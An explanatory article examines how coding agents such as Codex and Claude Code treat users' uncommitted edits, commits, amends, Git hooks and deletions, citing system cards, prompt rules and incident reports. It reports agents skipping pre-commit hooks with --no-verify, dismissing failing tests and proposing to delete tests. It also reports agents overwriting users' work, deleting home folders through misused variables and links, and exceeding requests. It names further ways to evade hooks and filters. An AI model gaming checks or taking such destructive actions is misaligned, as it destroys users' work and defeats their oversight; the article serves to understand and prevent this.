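In the prompt for Codex CLI, which is in a public repository, OpenAI tells the model that the project may already contain changes the user hasn't committed. The model must not revert edits it didn't make unless the user asks. If unexpected changes appear while it is working, it should stop and ask the user what to do.

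Suppose Codex is improving the layout of index.html while Maya, in another window, corrects a price in prices.csv. Before finishing, Codex runs `git status` to list changed files and sees prices.csv, which it has no record of editing. To leave a tidy result, it may assume it changed the file by accident and run `git restore prices.csv`. That would erase Maya's correction, and Git couldn't recover it because she hadn't staged or committed it.

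Claude Code's list of six doesn't name that command. OpenAI's rule covers it because the rule concerns whose work the agent removes, not how. It would also cover an agent that restored the old contents of prices.csv with the ordinary file-editing tool instead of Git. But a rule about edits in the working tree doesn't protect Tom's commit on the server.

The rule depends on the agent knowing which edits are its own, which gets harder over a session of several hours, particularly once the harness has replaced the early part of the conversation with a summary. Formatting tools, build scripts and other agents working in the same folder also change files all the time. An agent that follows the instruction to stop each time will annoy the user over changes that nobody cares about.

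OpenAI has changed this part of the prompt over time. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, mentions extra prompting in Codex CLI so that the model "gracefully clarifies conflicting edits with the user before proceeding". The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published five months later in July, says that OpenAI tested and deployed earlier models with additional cautionary prompting, but trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting people's work even without that prompting. The card doesn't reproduce the prompting, so it's unclear from the card which lines GPT-5.6 no longer receives.

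### How OpenAI trained and tested for this

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt data-destructive actions when they came across the user's edits during a run, which is why OpenAI is interested in those edits. The card also notes that simple requests like "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can hide dangerous commands, such as `rm -rf`, `git clean -xfd`, `git reset --hard` and `push --force`.

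OpenAI addressed this problem through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and receives a reward when it does well. A second model played the user and made conflicting edits while Codex worked, and OpenAI rewarded Codex for not reverting them. The company described this training for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and in almost the same words for GPT-5.2-Codex in December and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

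As described, the reward is for leaving the user's changes alone, not for noticing them, asking about them or fitting the new code around them. A model could earn it by ignoring the user's edits, which is better than deleting them but isn't cooperation. That may be why OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt to clarify conflicts.

OpenAI also built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. According to the July card, OpenAI plants the changes and data adversarially, where the model is likely to run into them, so a score of 0.76 doesn't mean that the agent destroys something in a quarter of ordinary sessions. None of the cards gives the number of tasks or a margin of error.

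OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) introduced a second, harder test. After a long run in a folder where a simulated user has also been working, the model has to undo its own changes without touching the user's. The table combines scores from several cards. The best possible score is 1, and a dash means the cards give no figure.

| Model | Destructive actions avoided | Own work perfectly reverted | User's work preserved |
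| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 (April), 0.88 (July) | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | – | – |

The first four scores come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). The score rose by only five points from GPT-5.1-Codex to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the first model for which OpenAI described the simulated user. The largest increase came later, from 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex to 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI described the same training for both of those models, and the difference it mentioned was the extra prompting.

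The prompt may account for most of the 12 points, especially as OpenAI later confirmed that it had used such prompting in its tests. But GPT-5.3-Codex was also a stronger model overall, and OpenAI didn't publish its score without the prompting, which would show how much the prompting contributed.

Small differences in this column mean very little. GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) and 0.88 when OpenAI reran the comparison in July, possibly on a slightly newer version of the model. The scores of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking also differ by 0.02.

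### Undoing the agent's own work

The second test matters when a user tells an agent to undo what it just did. If Maya asks for this, the agent has to separate its own edits from hers, sometimes within a single file. The obvious command, `git restore .`, returns every file to its last staged or committed version, so it would remove her new prices along with the agent's changes.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on the first test but only 0.08 for preserving the user's work on the second, which was lower than its predecessor's score. A model can therefore learn to leave unfamiliar edits alone while building something and still destroy them when asked to clean up, so the first test alone would have greatly overstated how well the model protects the user's work.

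OpenAI then also trained its models on this task by having them revert their own changes after long runs while protecting a simulated user's work. GPT-5.4 Thinking improved to 0.53 on preserving that work. GPT-5.5 raised the score for perfect reversion from 0.18 to 0.52, but the score for preserving the user's work rose only from 0.53 to 0.57. OpenAI calls the overall result a significant improvement, and it is, though mostly in how completely the agent undoes its own edits. If the scores are shares of test runs, GPT-5.5 still damaged the user's work in more than four runs out of ten. The test cases were deliberately hard, but asking an agent to undo its own changes is an ordinary request.

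Maya can avoid most of this risk by committing before she hands over the folder. Her work is then in Git's database, so even a careless `git restore .` discards only what she has typed since.

### Caution without the extra prompt

The GPT-5.6 models came out in July 2026 and scored lower than GPT-5.5 on the first test. OpenAI presents Sol, the largest of the three, as still strong and only slightly below its predecessor. That description is fair for Sol, which scored 0.83, but less fair for Luna, the cheapest, which scored 0.73, below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

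OpenAI also reports a combined score, which counts a run only if the model completed the task correctly and overwrote nothing. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44, Terra 0.37 and Luna 0.32. The combined score corrects a flaw in the first measure, which gives a perfect score to an agent that does nothing. If both scores are shares of the same runs, Sol completed the task correctly in about 53% of the runs in which it overwrote nothing, and GPT-5.5 in about 50%.

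Whether the change was good depends on how a user weighs failed tasks against destructive actions. OpenAI argues that GPT-5.6 gets just as much work done safely with less guidance in the prompt. But failures to avoid a destructive action rose from 12% to 17% of the total, and these are worse for Maya because she can ask the agent to retry a failed task but can't recover her notes from Git. The card also reports that GPT-5.6 tends to go beyond what the user wanted in coding tasks more than GPT-5.5 did, though at low absolute rates, which fits with a loss of caution.

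OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a different kind of test for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model from September 2026. The tasks were set in realistic workplace programs, such as email, messaging and project management, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files or records. Astra took a destructive action in none of the tasks, compared with 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.4% each for Terra and Luna. OpenAI has since published a card for GPT-6.1 Terra and October updates for two smaller GPT-6 models, according to its index page, *Deployment safety*.

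The workplace tasks aren't about Git, but OpenAI ran each model on them with and without a written confirmation policy, a comparison missing from the overwrite test. The policy tells the model when it must stop and get the user's approval. With it, the rate of destructive actions fell to 0.0% for all three GPT-5.6 models. The starting rates were low, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks behind them. Even so, only the policy differed between the two conditions, which makes this better evidence than the jump between two Codex models that written rules reduce destructive actions.

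## Commits, amendments and skipped hooks

The other Git actions that vendors restrict look harmless compared with a hard reset. If an agent makes an unwanted commit, the user can run `git reset --soft HEAD~1`, which takes the commit off the branch and leaves the files as they are. Amending a commit leaves the old version in the reflog for about 30 days, and skipping a Git hook deletes nothing.

Only the rule on amending exists mainly to protect earlier work. Vendors forbid unrequested commits because the decision to commit belongs to the user, and they forbid skipping hooks because the project relies on the checks the hooks run.

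### Commits nobody asked for

The Git instructions that david-crespo extracted from Claude Code 2.1.69 (March 2026) contain the ban on unrequested commits twice. Near the top, Anthropic tells the model to commit only when the user requests it, and to ask if that is unclear. The last safety rule repeats the ban, with the reason that otherwise "the user will feel that you are being too proactive".

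That is an odd reason for a safety rule, because it concerns the user's irritation rather than any damage. It does fit the overeager behaviour Anthropic has seen in its models, and an unwanted commit also causes practical trouble.

Suppose Maya asks the agent to fix a typo in the contact form, and it commits the fix without asking. She normally checks its work with `git diff`, which shows unstaged edits. Now the command shows only her own price changes, so she may conclude that the agent did nothing.

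The commit may also contain more than the fix. According to Git's manual, a new commit contains the current contents of the index (the staging area). Maya had staged her half-finished headline, so it goes in along with the typo fix, and her next `git push` sends both to Tom. If the agent stages its work with `git add -A`, which takes in every changed and untracked file, her private notes.txt goes in too. In version 2.1.69, Anthropic tells the model to add files by name, because `git add -A` can pick up passwords. A password is easy to remove from a local commit, but after a push other people may already have copied it.

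There is a reasonable case against banning unrequested commits. *The Repeated Amend*, a chapter of the Git guide *Happy Git with R*, compares commits to a climber's anchors, since you can't fall past the last one. By that reasoning, an agent that commits after every step is safer than one that leaves hours of edits where a single `git restore .` can erase them. But Maya can ask for frequent commits at the start of a session. If the agent makes them unasked, she can't easily tell which commits to look for.

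An agent can also suggest a commit and leave the decision to the user. In one of OpenAI's prompts for Codex CLI, which Tech Dev Notes' *prompts/gpt_5_codex_prompt.md* reproduces from version 0.148.0-alpha.5, the model may briefly offer a commit as a logical next step. The prompt does not explicitly ban unrequested commits, but OpenAI writes a separate prompt for each of several models, and another may include a ban. Users seem to expect to ask for commits themselves. Willison's 2026 guide to working with coding agents, for example, includes committing among the things to prompt an agent for.

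### The opposite rule in the cloud

OpenAI launched a cloud version of Codex in May 2025 with instructions to commit its changes using Git. *System Prompt of Codex*, an extracted copy of those instructions, tells the model that "Only committed code will be evaluated" and that it must leave the working tree "in a clean state", meaning with no uncommitted changes.

The two vendors' rules differ mainly because of who owns the working copy. In the cloud, Codex works in a container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the repository. Nobody else has unfinished edits there. Codex commits its changes to deliver the result, which the user can then review as a pull request. On Maya's laptop, the agent edits her own files, so she has the result as soon as it saves them, without a commit.

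The user keeps the final decision in both products. In the cloud she makes it later, when she accepts or rejects the pull request.

It isn't clear who or what does the evaluating. OpenAI may have meant the user's review, an automatic check, or the scoring of the model's attempts during training. In each case, the sentence gives the model a strong reason to make sure its commit succeeds.

OpenAI's cloud instructions would do harm on a laptop, because an agent would have to commit, stash or delete Maya's notes.txt and her new prices to leave her folder clean. A prompt written for one setting is therefore risky to copy into another, even though each line is sensible where OpenAI used it.

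### Amending after a failed hook

In version 2.1.69, Anthropic explains to the model how an amend can go wrong after a hook rejects a commit. The same failure can happen in Maya's project, where the latest commit on her branch is the contact form, 90ac1d5. She asks the agent to add rye bread to the price list and commit the change.

1. The agent adds a line to prices.csv, stages the file and runs `git commit -m "Add rye bread"`.
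2. The pre-commit hook finds the price "4,80", which has a comma where it needs a point, and reports failure. Git abandons the commit, so the branch still ends at 90ac1d5.
3. The agent corrects the price and stages the file again.
4. Assuming that its commit exists and only needs correcting, it runs `git commit --amend -m "Add rye bread"`.

Git amends the latest commit on the branch, which is the contact form:

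```
before:    2be7704 <--- 90ac1d5                  (gallery, form)
intended:  2be7704 <--- 90ac1d5 <--- 5ae19c7     (gallery, form, rye bread)
result:    2be7704 <--- d83f5b2                  (gallery, form + rye bread)
```

The hook passes this time, so the agent gets no warning of its mistake. The new commit contains both changes under the message "Add rye bread", and the contact form no longer appears in any commit message.

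The form is still in the new commit, and the reflog still leads to 90ac1d5, so the harm here is milder than Anthropic's warning that such an amend "may result in destroying work or losing previous changes". But both changes are now in one commit, so Maya can't revert the rye bread change without also reverting the form.

The problem is worse if she had already pushed the contact form. Her branch then diverges from the server's, Git rejects the next ordinary push, and an agent trying to finish may force push. If the latest commit is Tom's, an amend keeps his name as the author by default, so he would be listed as the author of a price that Maya's agent wrote.

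### How Claude Code's rule on amending changed

Anthropic used to allow some amends that the user hadn't requested. According to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*, version 2.0 (September 2025) permitted an amend only when the user explicitly asked for it or when the model was adding edits made by a pre-commit hook. The model had to check the commit's authorship first.

The second case has a sensible use. Some hooks reformat the code they check, and the commit may succeed while the reformatted files stay in the working tree. Amending adds them to the commit and keeps the history tidy. But pre-commit, a popular tool for managing such hooks, reports failure whenever a hook changes a file. The failure stops the commit, so there is no new commit to amend, even though the agent sees the kind of edits the exception describes. A model that followed the 2.0 wording could easily make the mistake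 in the rye bread example.

Anthropic tightened the rule by version 2.0.71, in which three conditions all had to hold. A user of Cursor, an AI code editor, found the same wording in that product's prompt and quoted it in a forum post, *System prompt's `git commit --amend` rules cause unnecessary deliberation*. The user got the text by asking the agent, which is normally weak evidence, but it matches the extracted Claude Code text almost word for word. The conditions are:

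- The user explicitly requested the amend, or the commit succeeded and a pre-commit hook then changed files that belong in it.
- The agent created the latest commit in the current conversation, which it should verify by printing the author's name and email address.
- Nobody has pushed the commit to the server.

The check in the second condition would protect Tom's commits but not Maya's. Claude Code normally commits under the user's own Git identity, so the command prints Maya's name whether she or the agent made the commit.

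That condition caused a different problem for the Cursor user, who asked the agent to amend a commit they had just made themselves. The rule seemed to forbid this, so the agent deliberated for about 16 seconds before going ahead. The user proposed that the agent should amend only when explicitly asked, and after checking whether the commit is already on the server.

By version 2.1.69, Anthropic had adopted a simpler rule in Claude Code. The model must create a new commit unless the user explicitly requests an amend. After a hook failure, it should fix the problem, stage the files again and make a new commit. The model no longer has to work out whether the last commit succeeded, who made it or whether it has been pushed, any of which it could get wrong.

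Under the new rule, Maya gets an extra small commit when a hook reformats files, which she can merge into the previous one later if it bothers her. That seems a good tradeoff. But the simpler rule dropped a useful safeguard, because it doesn't tell the model to check whether a commit has already been pushed when Maya asks to amend it, and she may have forgotten that she pushed it.

OpenAI gave Codex CLI much the same rule. The copy of the prompt from Tech Dev Notes forbids amending a commit unless the user explicitly requests it. The cloud version banned amending existing commits outright.

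### What the flags skip

Anthropic's rule on hooks names two flags, `--no-verify` and `--no-gpg-sign`, and bans their use unless the user explicitly requests it. The hooks that `--no-verify` skips depend on the command, according to adamj.eu's *Git* (2023). With `git commit`, it skips the pre-commit hook, which typically runs tests or formatting checks, and the commit-msg hook, which can enforce a format for commit messages. With `git push`, it skips the pre-push hook, which some teams use for slower tests.

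The flag affects only hooks on the user's machine. If the team's server runs the same tests after a push, skipping a hook mostly wastes time, because the failure shows up later. But some hooks check for passwords before a commit, and catching a password after the push is too late. In Maya's project the server runs no checks, so only the local hook would catch a price with a comma in it.

The `--no-gpg-sign` flag creates an unsigned commit even when the user's settings call for a signed one. GPG is a program that can sign a commit with a programmer's private key so that others can verify whose key signed it, and teams with strict security rules may require such signatures. Anthropic groups the flag with those that skip hooks, although it doesn't skip one. *Block No-Verify Hook*, a set of community instructions for blocking such flags in Claude Code, lists hooks and GPG signing as separate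 safety mechanisms. Anthropic's grouping is inaccurate but practical, since both kinds of flag remove a safeguard and leave the files untouched. An agent might use `--no-gpg-sign` when GPG prompts for a passphrase in a window that the agent can't type into.

### Why an agent would skip a hook

When a failing test in a pre-commit hook blocks a commit, an agent can fix the code, which may take an hour, or skip the hook by adding the `--no-verify` flag. Git reports a successful commit either way.

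In *Claude Code* (2025), the software architect Chris Richardson describes having Claude Code work through a plan task by task, writing tests and code and then committing. It often ignored failing tests, saying that the failures came from configuration problems and weren't critical. He installed a pre-commit hook that ran every test and rejected any commit containing disabled ones, but Claude Code regularly bypassed it with `--no-verify`. Once, when the hook rejected a commit because of disabled tests, the agent proposed removing the test files.

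Richardson finally blocked the agent from using `git commit` and gave it a separate commit tool that couldn't bypass the hook. After that, the agent usually tried `git commit` first, was refused and switched to the tool. When the hook failed, it tried to fix the tests, and Richardson hadn't seen it delete tests or the hook itself. This suggests the agent had skipped the hook because doing so was easy, not because it couldn't fix the tests.

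His account doesn't show that the agent disobeyed Anthropic's rule, because the agent may never have received it. He wrote in September 2025, the month Anthropic launched version 2.0, and the Git section in 1.x had no rule about hooks.

In *How I Stopped My AI Coding Assistant from Cheating on Git Hooks*, a second developer, tupe12334, describes discovering the habit only by looking through the project's history, where a commit by Claude Code had the flag at the end of the command. Both accounts suggest that users may not notice when this happens, but they don't show how common it is, since both come from people annoyed enough to build a tool against the problem.

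Agents can also avoid a hook without using `--no-verify`. According to adamj.eu, `git commit` accepts `-n` as a short form. An agent can change a Git setting so that Git looks for hooks in an empty folder, which is another reason for the ban on updating the configuration. It can also weaken the tests, as Richardson's agent did. The "etc" after Anthropic's two flags covers such methods, but an automatic filter has to list each one.

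*Forcing Claude Code to Reliably Pass Lint with Lefthook* recommends a Claude Code permission rule that blocks commands beginning with `git commit --no-verify`, and claims that this completely prevents the agent from running the command. But Claude Code compares such a rule with the start of the command, so the commit that tupe12334 found, which has the message first and the flag last, would get through. The article does note that local hooks don't run for commits made by Claude Code Action, the version that runs on GitHub, because it creates them through GitHub's API.

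### When a user may properly ask

Programmers skip hooks for good reasons too. Graphite's *Understanding Git commit hooks* mentions hooks that are faulty or out of date, debugging, bulk changes that would trigger the same checks repeatedly, and trivial edits that don't justify the wait. Suppose Maya adds a heading line to prices.csv, and her hook rejects the commit because the heading isn't a number. She wrote the hook and knows it is wrong, so she can reasonably tell the agent to skip it for this commit and fix it afterwards.

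The agent could reach the same conclusion on its own, and sometimes it would be right. But the excuses Richardson collected, that tests fail because of the setup and don't matter for the main function, are very similar to Graphite's reasons. An agent under pressure to finish may be biased toward accepting them, and it often doesn't know why the team added the check. So the exception should depend on the user's request, not the agent's opinion of the hook. A request to commit isn't enough, since Maya may not know yet that the hook will fail.

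Some teams let people, but not agents, skip hooks. In the Lefthook article, a developer who needs to skip a hook makes the commit by hand from another terminal. tupe12334 also blocks the flag that skips hooks only for agents. Committing by hand takes the developer a few seconds and avoids any argument about what the user meant.

### Turning the Git instructions off

The user can remove all of these rules from Claude Code's default prompt by turning off the includeGitInstructions setting. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code settings*, this also removes a snapshot of `git status` from the prompt, so the model has to run the command to find out that Maya has uncommitted files.

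Claude Code can read the setting from a file in the project folder that teams share through Git, so if one developer turns the Git instructions off there, teammates lose them too. A teammate can override the project's file with a local one. If set, the environment variable CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_GIT_INSTRUCTIONS takes precedence over the setting.

The slash commands that create commits have their own, shorter rules. The table compares the three texts in version 2.1.69 on the rules discussed here.

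| Rule | Default instructions | /commit | /commit-push-pr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commit only when the user asks | Yes | No | No |
| Make a new commit instead of amending | Yes, with the hook failure explained | Yes, without the explanation | No |
| Don't skip hooks unless the user asks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prefer staging files by name | Yes | No | No |
| Leave out files that probably contain secrets | Yes, and warn a user who asks for them | Yes, and warn a user who asks for them | Yes, without the warning |

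The missing ban in the first row makes sense, because a user who types /commit has asked for a commit. Anthropic's *Commit Commands*, which describes a plugin with commands of the same names, explains that /commit stages and commits the changes automatically, so the user hasn't necessarily agreed to every file in the commit. Maya's notes.txt could easily be included, because there is no preference for staging files by name and the file isn't a likely place for passwords.

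The gap in /commit-push-pr is more serious because that command also pushes the commit. With the default instructions switched off, it has no rule against amending after a failed hook. If the amended commit had already been pushed, Git would reject an ordinary push, and the command's own ban on unrequested force pushes would be the only written rule protecting Tom's copy of the branch.

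## Deleting files and directories

When an agent discards work through Git, the user can often recover some of it from Git's database. Files deleted from the command line can rarely be recovered, because `rm` and the usual Windows commands bypass the trash folder and keep no record of what they delete. The terminal's history may contain `rm -rf "$WORK"`, but it won't show which folder `$WORK` referred to or what files were in it.

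Recovery software helps less than it used to. On an older disk, the contents of a deleted file stay in place until something overwrites them. With a solid-state drive, the operating system sends the drive a list of blocks that are no longer in use, and the drive can clear them immediately. The CyberSec Guru describes a Claude Code user whose recovery programs could still list the names of the deleted files but found only zeros where the contents had been.

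The loss can also go unnoticed. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post about Codex, cites a bug report in which 417 session transcripts vanished from Codex's data folder while the Windows app was running. For about four hours, the app logged no error and didn't notify the user.

`rm` can also affect files in more places than `git restore .`, which acts inside one repository. `rm` can delete any path the user has permission to delete, and the shell often determines that path only when it runs the command.

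### How a cleanup command reaches the wrong folder

Suppose an agent wants to test the program that builds Maya's website without touching her real settings. Many programs look for their settings in the user's home folder, and the shell keeps that folder's location in a variable called HOME. So the agent points HOME at a temporary folder for the test and cleans up afterwards:

```
HOME=/tmp/bakery-test ./run-tests
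rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The mistake is hard to spot by reading each line alone. A value placed in front of a command applies only to that command, so HOME is /Users/maya again on the second line. The shell substitutes that path before `rm` starts, and `rm` deletes her documents, photos and the bakery project. The same thing can happen if the agent sets HOME in one tool call and deletes in the next, because some harnesses start a fresh shell for every call.

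A variable with its own name is much safer:

```
TEST_HOME=$(mktemp -d)
HOME="$TEST_HOME" ./run-tests
rm -rf "$TEST_HOME"
```

If TEST_HOME loses its value here, `rm` deletes nothing. But if the agent had written `rm -rf "$TEST_HOME"/*`, an empty variable would turn the command into `rm -rf /*`, which tries to delete everything under the root directory.

A single character can do the same damage. Docker, whose software isolates programs from the computer they run on, describes a November 2025 bug report in which Claude Code mistakenly created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. The shell reads `~` as the user's home folder. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes a script that was meant to delete Python's cache folders but erased a drive because of a misplaced backslash. *Potential destructive command mis-parsing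 on Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a command that passed through two shells before it reached the deletion program. The author suspects that the folder's name was lost on the way, which left the whole workspace as the target.

The second way to reach the wrong place is through a link, which looks like an ordinary folder but leads somewhere else. Suppose the agent makes a test copy of Maya's site, and to save space the copy's photos folder is a link to the real one. `rm -rf test-copy` removes the link and leaves the photos alone, but `rm -rf test-copy/photos/*` deletes the real photos, because the shell follows the link when it expands the star into a list of files. A script that goes through the folders one by one can also follow the link and delete the real photos.

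Sometimes the user set up the redirection long before the deletion. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user who had moved the Downloads, Documents and Videos folders to a second drive reports that Codex, running GPT-5.4, deleted about 240 GB from the new Downloads folder. The redirection may have contributed, though the post is only the user's own account.

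### GPT-5.6 and the home folder

In the second week of July 2026, Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had "accidentally deleted almost ALL of my Mac's files". His post had 4.5 million views, according to an article excerpted in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems. Other users then reported losses of their own. *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the developer Joey Kudish, who lost files but had backups, and Bruno Lemos, who lost a production database.

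Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, responded publicly, and Willison (2026) reproduced the core of his statement on July 16. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened when the user had enabled full access and was running Codex without a sandbox or auto-review. In these cases, the model tried to override HOME "to define a temporary directory" and deleted the real home folder instead. Sottiaux called this an honest mistake.

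He didn't publish the commands, so the two-line example above is only one way it could have happened. Redirecting HOME is common in testing, and even careful, because it keeps a program away from the user's real settings. The danger comes from using the same variable in the cleanup.

The permission settings explain why nothing stopped the command. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex CLI can write only to the active workspace by default. OpenAI defines full access as turning off the sandbox and setting the approval policy to "never", so Codex doesn't stop for permission prompts. OpenAI's auto-review has a second agent answer eligible permission prompts for the user, so it does nothing if there are no prompts.

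Vaughan argues in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that the default sandbox would have blocked the deletion. This is mostly right, but the sandbox permits writes inside the project. Many people keep their projects in the home folder, so `rm -rf "$HOME"` could still have deleted the project's files. Vaughan also writes that every reported deletion happened under full access, whereas Sottiaux claimed only that this was the most common case.

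Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how often this happened. Sottiaux said "extremely rarely" but gave no number of sessions, and nobody can work one out from social media posts, because people who didn't lose files had nothing to report. The problem wasn't entirely new, since the thread about the Windows app dates from March, before GPT-5.6 came out. However, OpenAI's own tests had found that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than its predecessor to go beyond what users asked.

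### What OpenAI changed

Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes the rest of Sottiaux's statement, in which he said OpenAI would update the developer message, guide more users towards safer permission modes and add safeguards to the harness. He promised a detailed post-mortem within days.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reported the first of these as an update to OpenAI's "developer docs". That would have been a much weaker measure, because documentation reaches only the people who read it, whereas the developer message is part of the prompt.

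Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, a second-hand account of Sottiaux's August follow-up, reports that OpenAI now instructs Codex to avoid reusing system environment variables, such as HOME, for temporary work. It doesn't quote the instruction, so the exact wording and any exceptions remain unclear. The instruction is a good idea because, as the second example shows, `rm` usually deletes nothing if a new variable loses its value, while HOME always points to something valuable.

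Daily News also mentions stronger automated checks for high-risk deletions and further reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relays The Decoder's reporting, makes the stronger claim that Codex now verifies the target of any deletion command before running it. It adds that OpenAI removed one way users could accidentally turn on full access.

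The difference between the two accounts matters because recognising a risky-looking command is easier than working out which folder it will delete. According to Vaughan, one of the harness changes came in version 0.144.5, released on July 16, which detects more ways of writing a forced `rm`, such as `rm -f -r`. Such a filter can detect `rm -rf $HOME`, but it would need the value of a variable called WORK to detect the same path stored there.

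The cautionary instructions that OpenAI dropped from the prompt for GPT-5.6 were about conflicting edits, so removing them probably didn't cause the HOME deletions. Still, one of OpenAI's first fixes for the deletions was to add to the prompt, presumably because a company can change a prompt in a day but can't retrain a model that fast.

### A prohibition that ran as a command

Vaughan reports that on August 4, a Windows user asked Codex to audit old Codex session files, and one of OpenAI's safety instructions led Codex to delete the user's home folder.

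Codex saves a transcript of every session, including the model's base instructions. The agent meant to read one of these transcripts, but it put the file's name where Bash, the shell, expects a program, so Bash tried to run the transcript as a script. The base instructions included `rm -rf $HOME` as an example of a command the model must never run. OpenAI had put the command between backticks, which mark code in formatted text, but Bash runs whatever is between backticks.

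Vaughan doesn't say when OpenAI added the example. It could be related to the July changes, but Vaughan traces it to the base instructions, while Sottiaux spoke of the developer message, a separate part of the prompt. The example does show that by early August at least one Codex prompt explicitly banned deleting the home folder.

This accident was very unusual, but a repeat is easy to prevent. Vaughan suggests describing forbidden commands in words, or writing them so that no shell can run them. Beno's tests of examples without command names suggest that the prohibition would be almost as effective, at least for strong models.

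### 48,000 files behind Windows junctions

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked for eleven repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data. The agent was to make and test the repairs on copies and leave the working files alone. Ten repairs went well. For the eleventh, the agent had to delete and rebuild the test copy, known as the mirror.

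The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links from one folder to another, and these led to the live files. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the agent wrote a Python script for the cleanup and included a safeguard against following symbolic links, a related type of link. The safeguard didn't cover junctions, so the script followed them into the working folders. It deleted 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the mirror.

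Since version 3.8, Python's standard function for deleting a folder tree has not deleted the contents of folders that junctions point to. If the agent wrote its own deletion routine, the standard function would have been safer. The agent did report the damage promptly, with the message "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something."

The script also deleted most of the local Git repository, including the folder that stores file versions. The index survived and still listed 7,221 paths, but it contains only names and identifiers. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) rightly concludes that a repository on the same disk isn't an independent backup.

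Many of the about 1,400 replies on Reddit scolded the developer for not pushing the project to GitHub. Pushing it would have helped, but probably less than they assumed. The index listed 7,221 files, while the script deleted 48,218 from the live folders. Some of the deleted files were Git's own, but most of the rest may never have been in Git, in which case only an ordinary backup would have saved them.

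All the press coverage relies on the developer's own account, without independent confirmation, and the Reddit post has since been taken down. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* includes "allegedly" in its headline, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* credits TechRadar. The story is plausible because the file counts are consistent and the mechanism is a familiar hazard on Windows.

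### Would asking for permission have helped?

In the early-2026 copies of Claude Code's prompt, Anthropic asks the agent to get confirmation before deleting files. OpenAI's ban on `rm -rf $HOME` and its instruction about system variables instead concern which locations a deletion might affect. Anthropic's rule, which covers a type of action, is much broader, but OpenAI's are closer to the mistake that users reported.

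Neither Anthropic's confirmation rule nor a similar one in Codex would reliably have prevented these accidents, because an agent can ask only about the deletion it believes it is making. If it believes it is removing its own temporary folder, it has little reason to ask, since the user would almost certainly not object to that. In the junction case, the developer had clearly told the agent to rebuild the mirror and leave the live files alone, and the agent apparently tried to follow both instructions.

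If the agent does ask, what it asks matters a great deal. The questions in this table are invented examples of what an agent might naturally write.

| Case | The agent's question | What resolving the path would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HOME reused for a test | Delete the temporary test folder? | The real home folder |
| Folder named `~` | Delete the stray folder? | The real home folder |
| Windows junctions | Delete the old mirror? | The mirror, unless the check also covers links inside it |
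| Transcript run as a script | Read the old session files? | Nothing, since the agent didn't know it was deleting anything |

A sensible user would say yes to all four. A permission prompt that shows the command itself is better, because the user might notice `rm -rf "$HOME"`. In the case with the junctions, though, the prompt might have shown only the name of a Python script.

A rule on checking the resolved target would tell the agent to print the full path first, with variables replaced and links followed, and then delete exactly that path. A model that expected /tmp/bakery-test but saw /Users/maya would have a good chance of stopping. The forum post about lost folder names proposed such a check, along with a refusal to delete the workspace, its parent folder or the root of a drive. It also argued that OpenAI shouldn't rely on the prompt alone for this.

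Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an accident in August 2026. Sebastien Guillemot had Claude write a script to clean up after other agents. Claude tested whether the script would flag the home folder as a dangerous target, and it did. Then the test's own cleanup step, which reused the same variable name, deleted the home folder. Claude hadn't applied the check to that step. Guillemot recovered most of his data from Git, session logs and other sources. A harness that checks every deletion doesn't depend on the model remembering to do so, although it would also have to check the commands inside scripts.

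In the junction case, checking the path would not have been enough, because the path to the old mirror was correct. Counting the files first would have helped if the count followed links the same way the deletion did. The agent would then have found 55,550 files, while the mirror itself contained 7,332.

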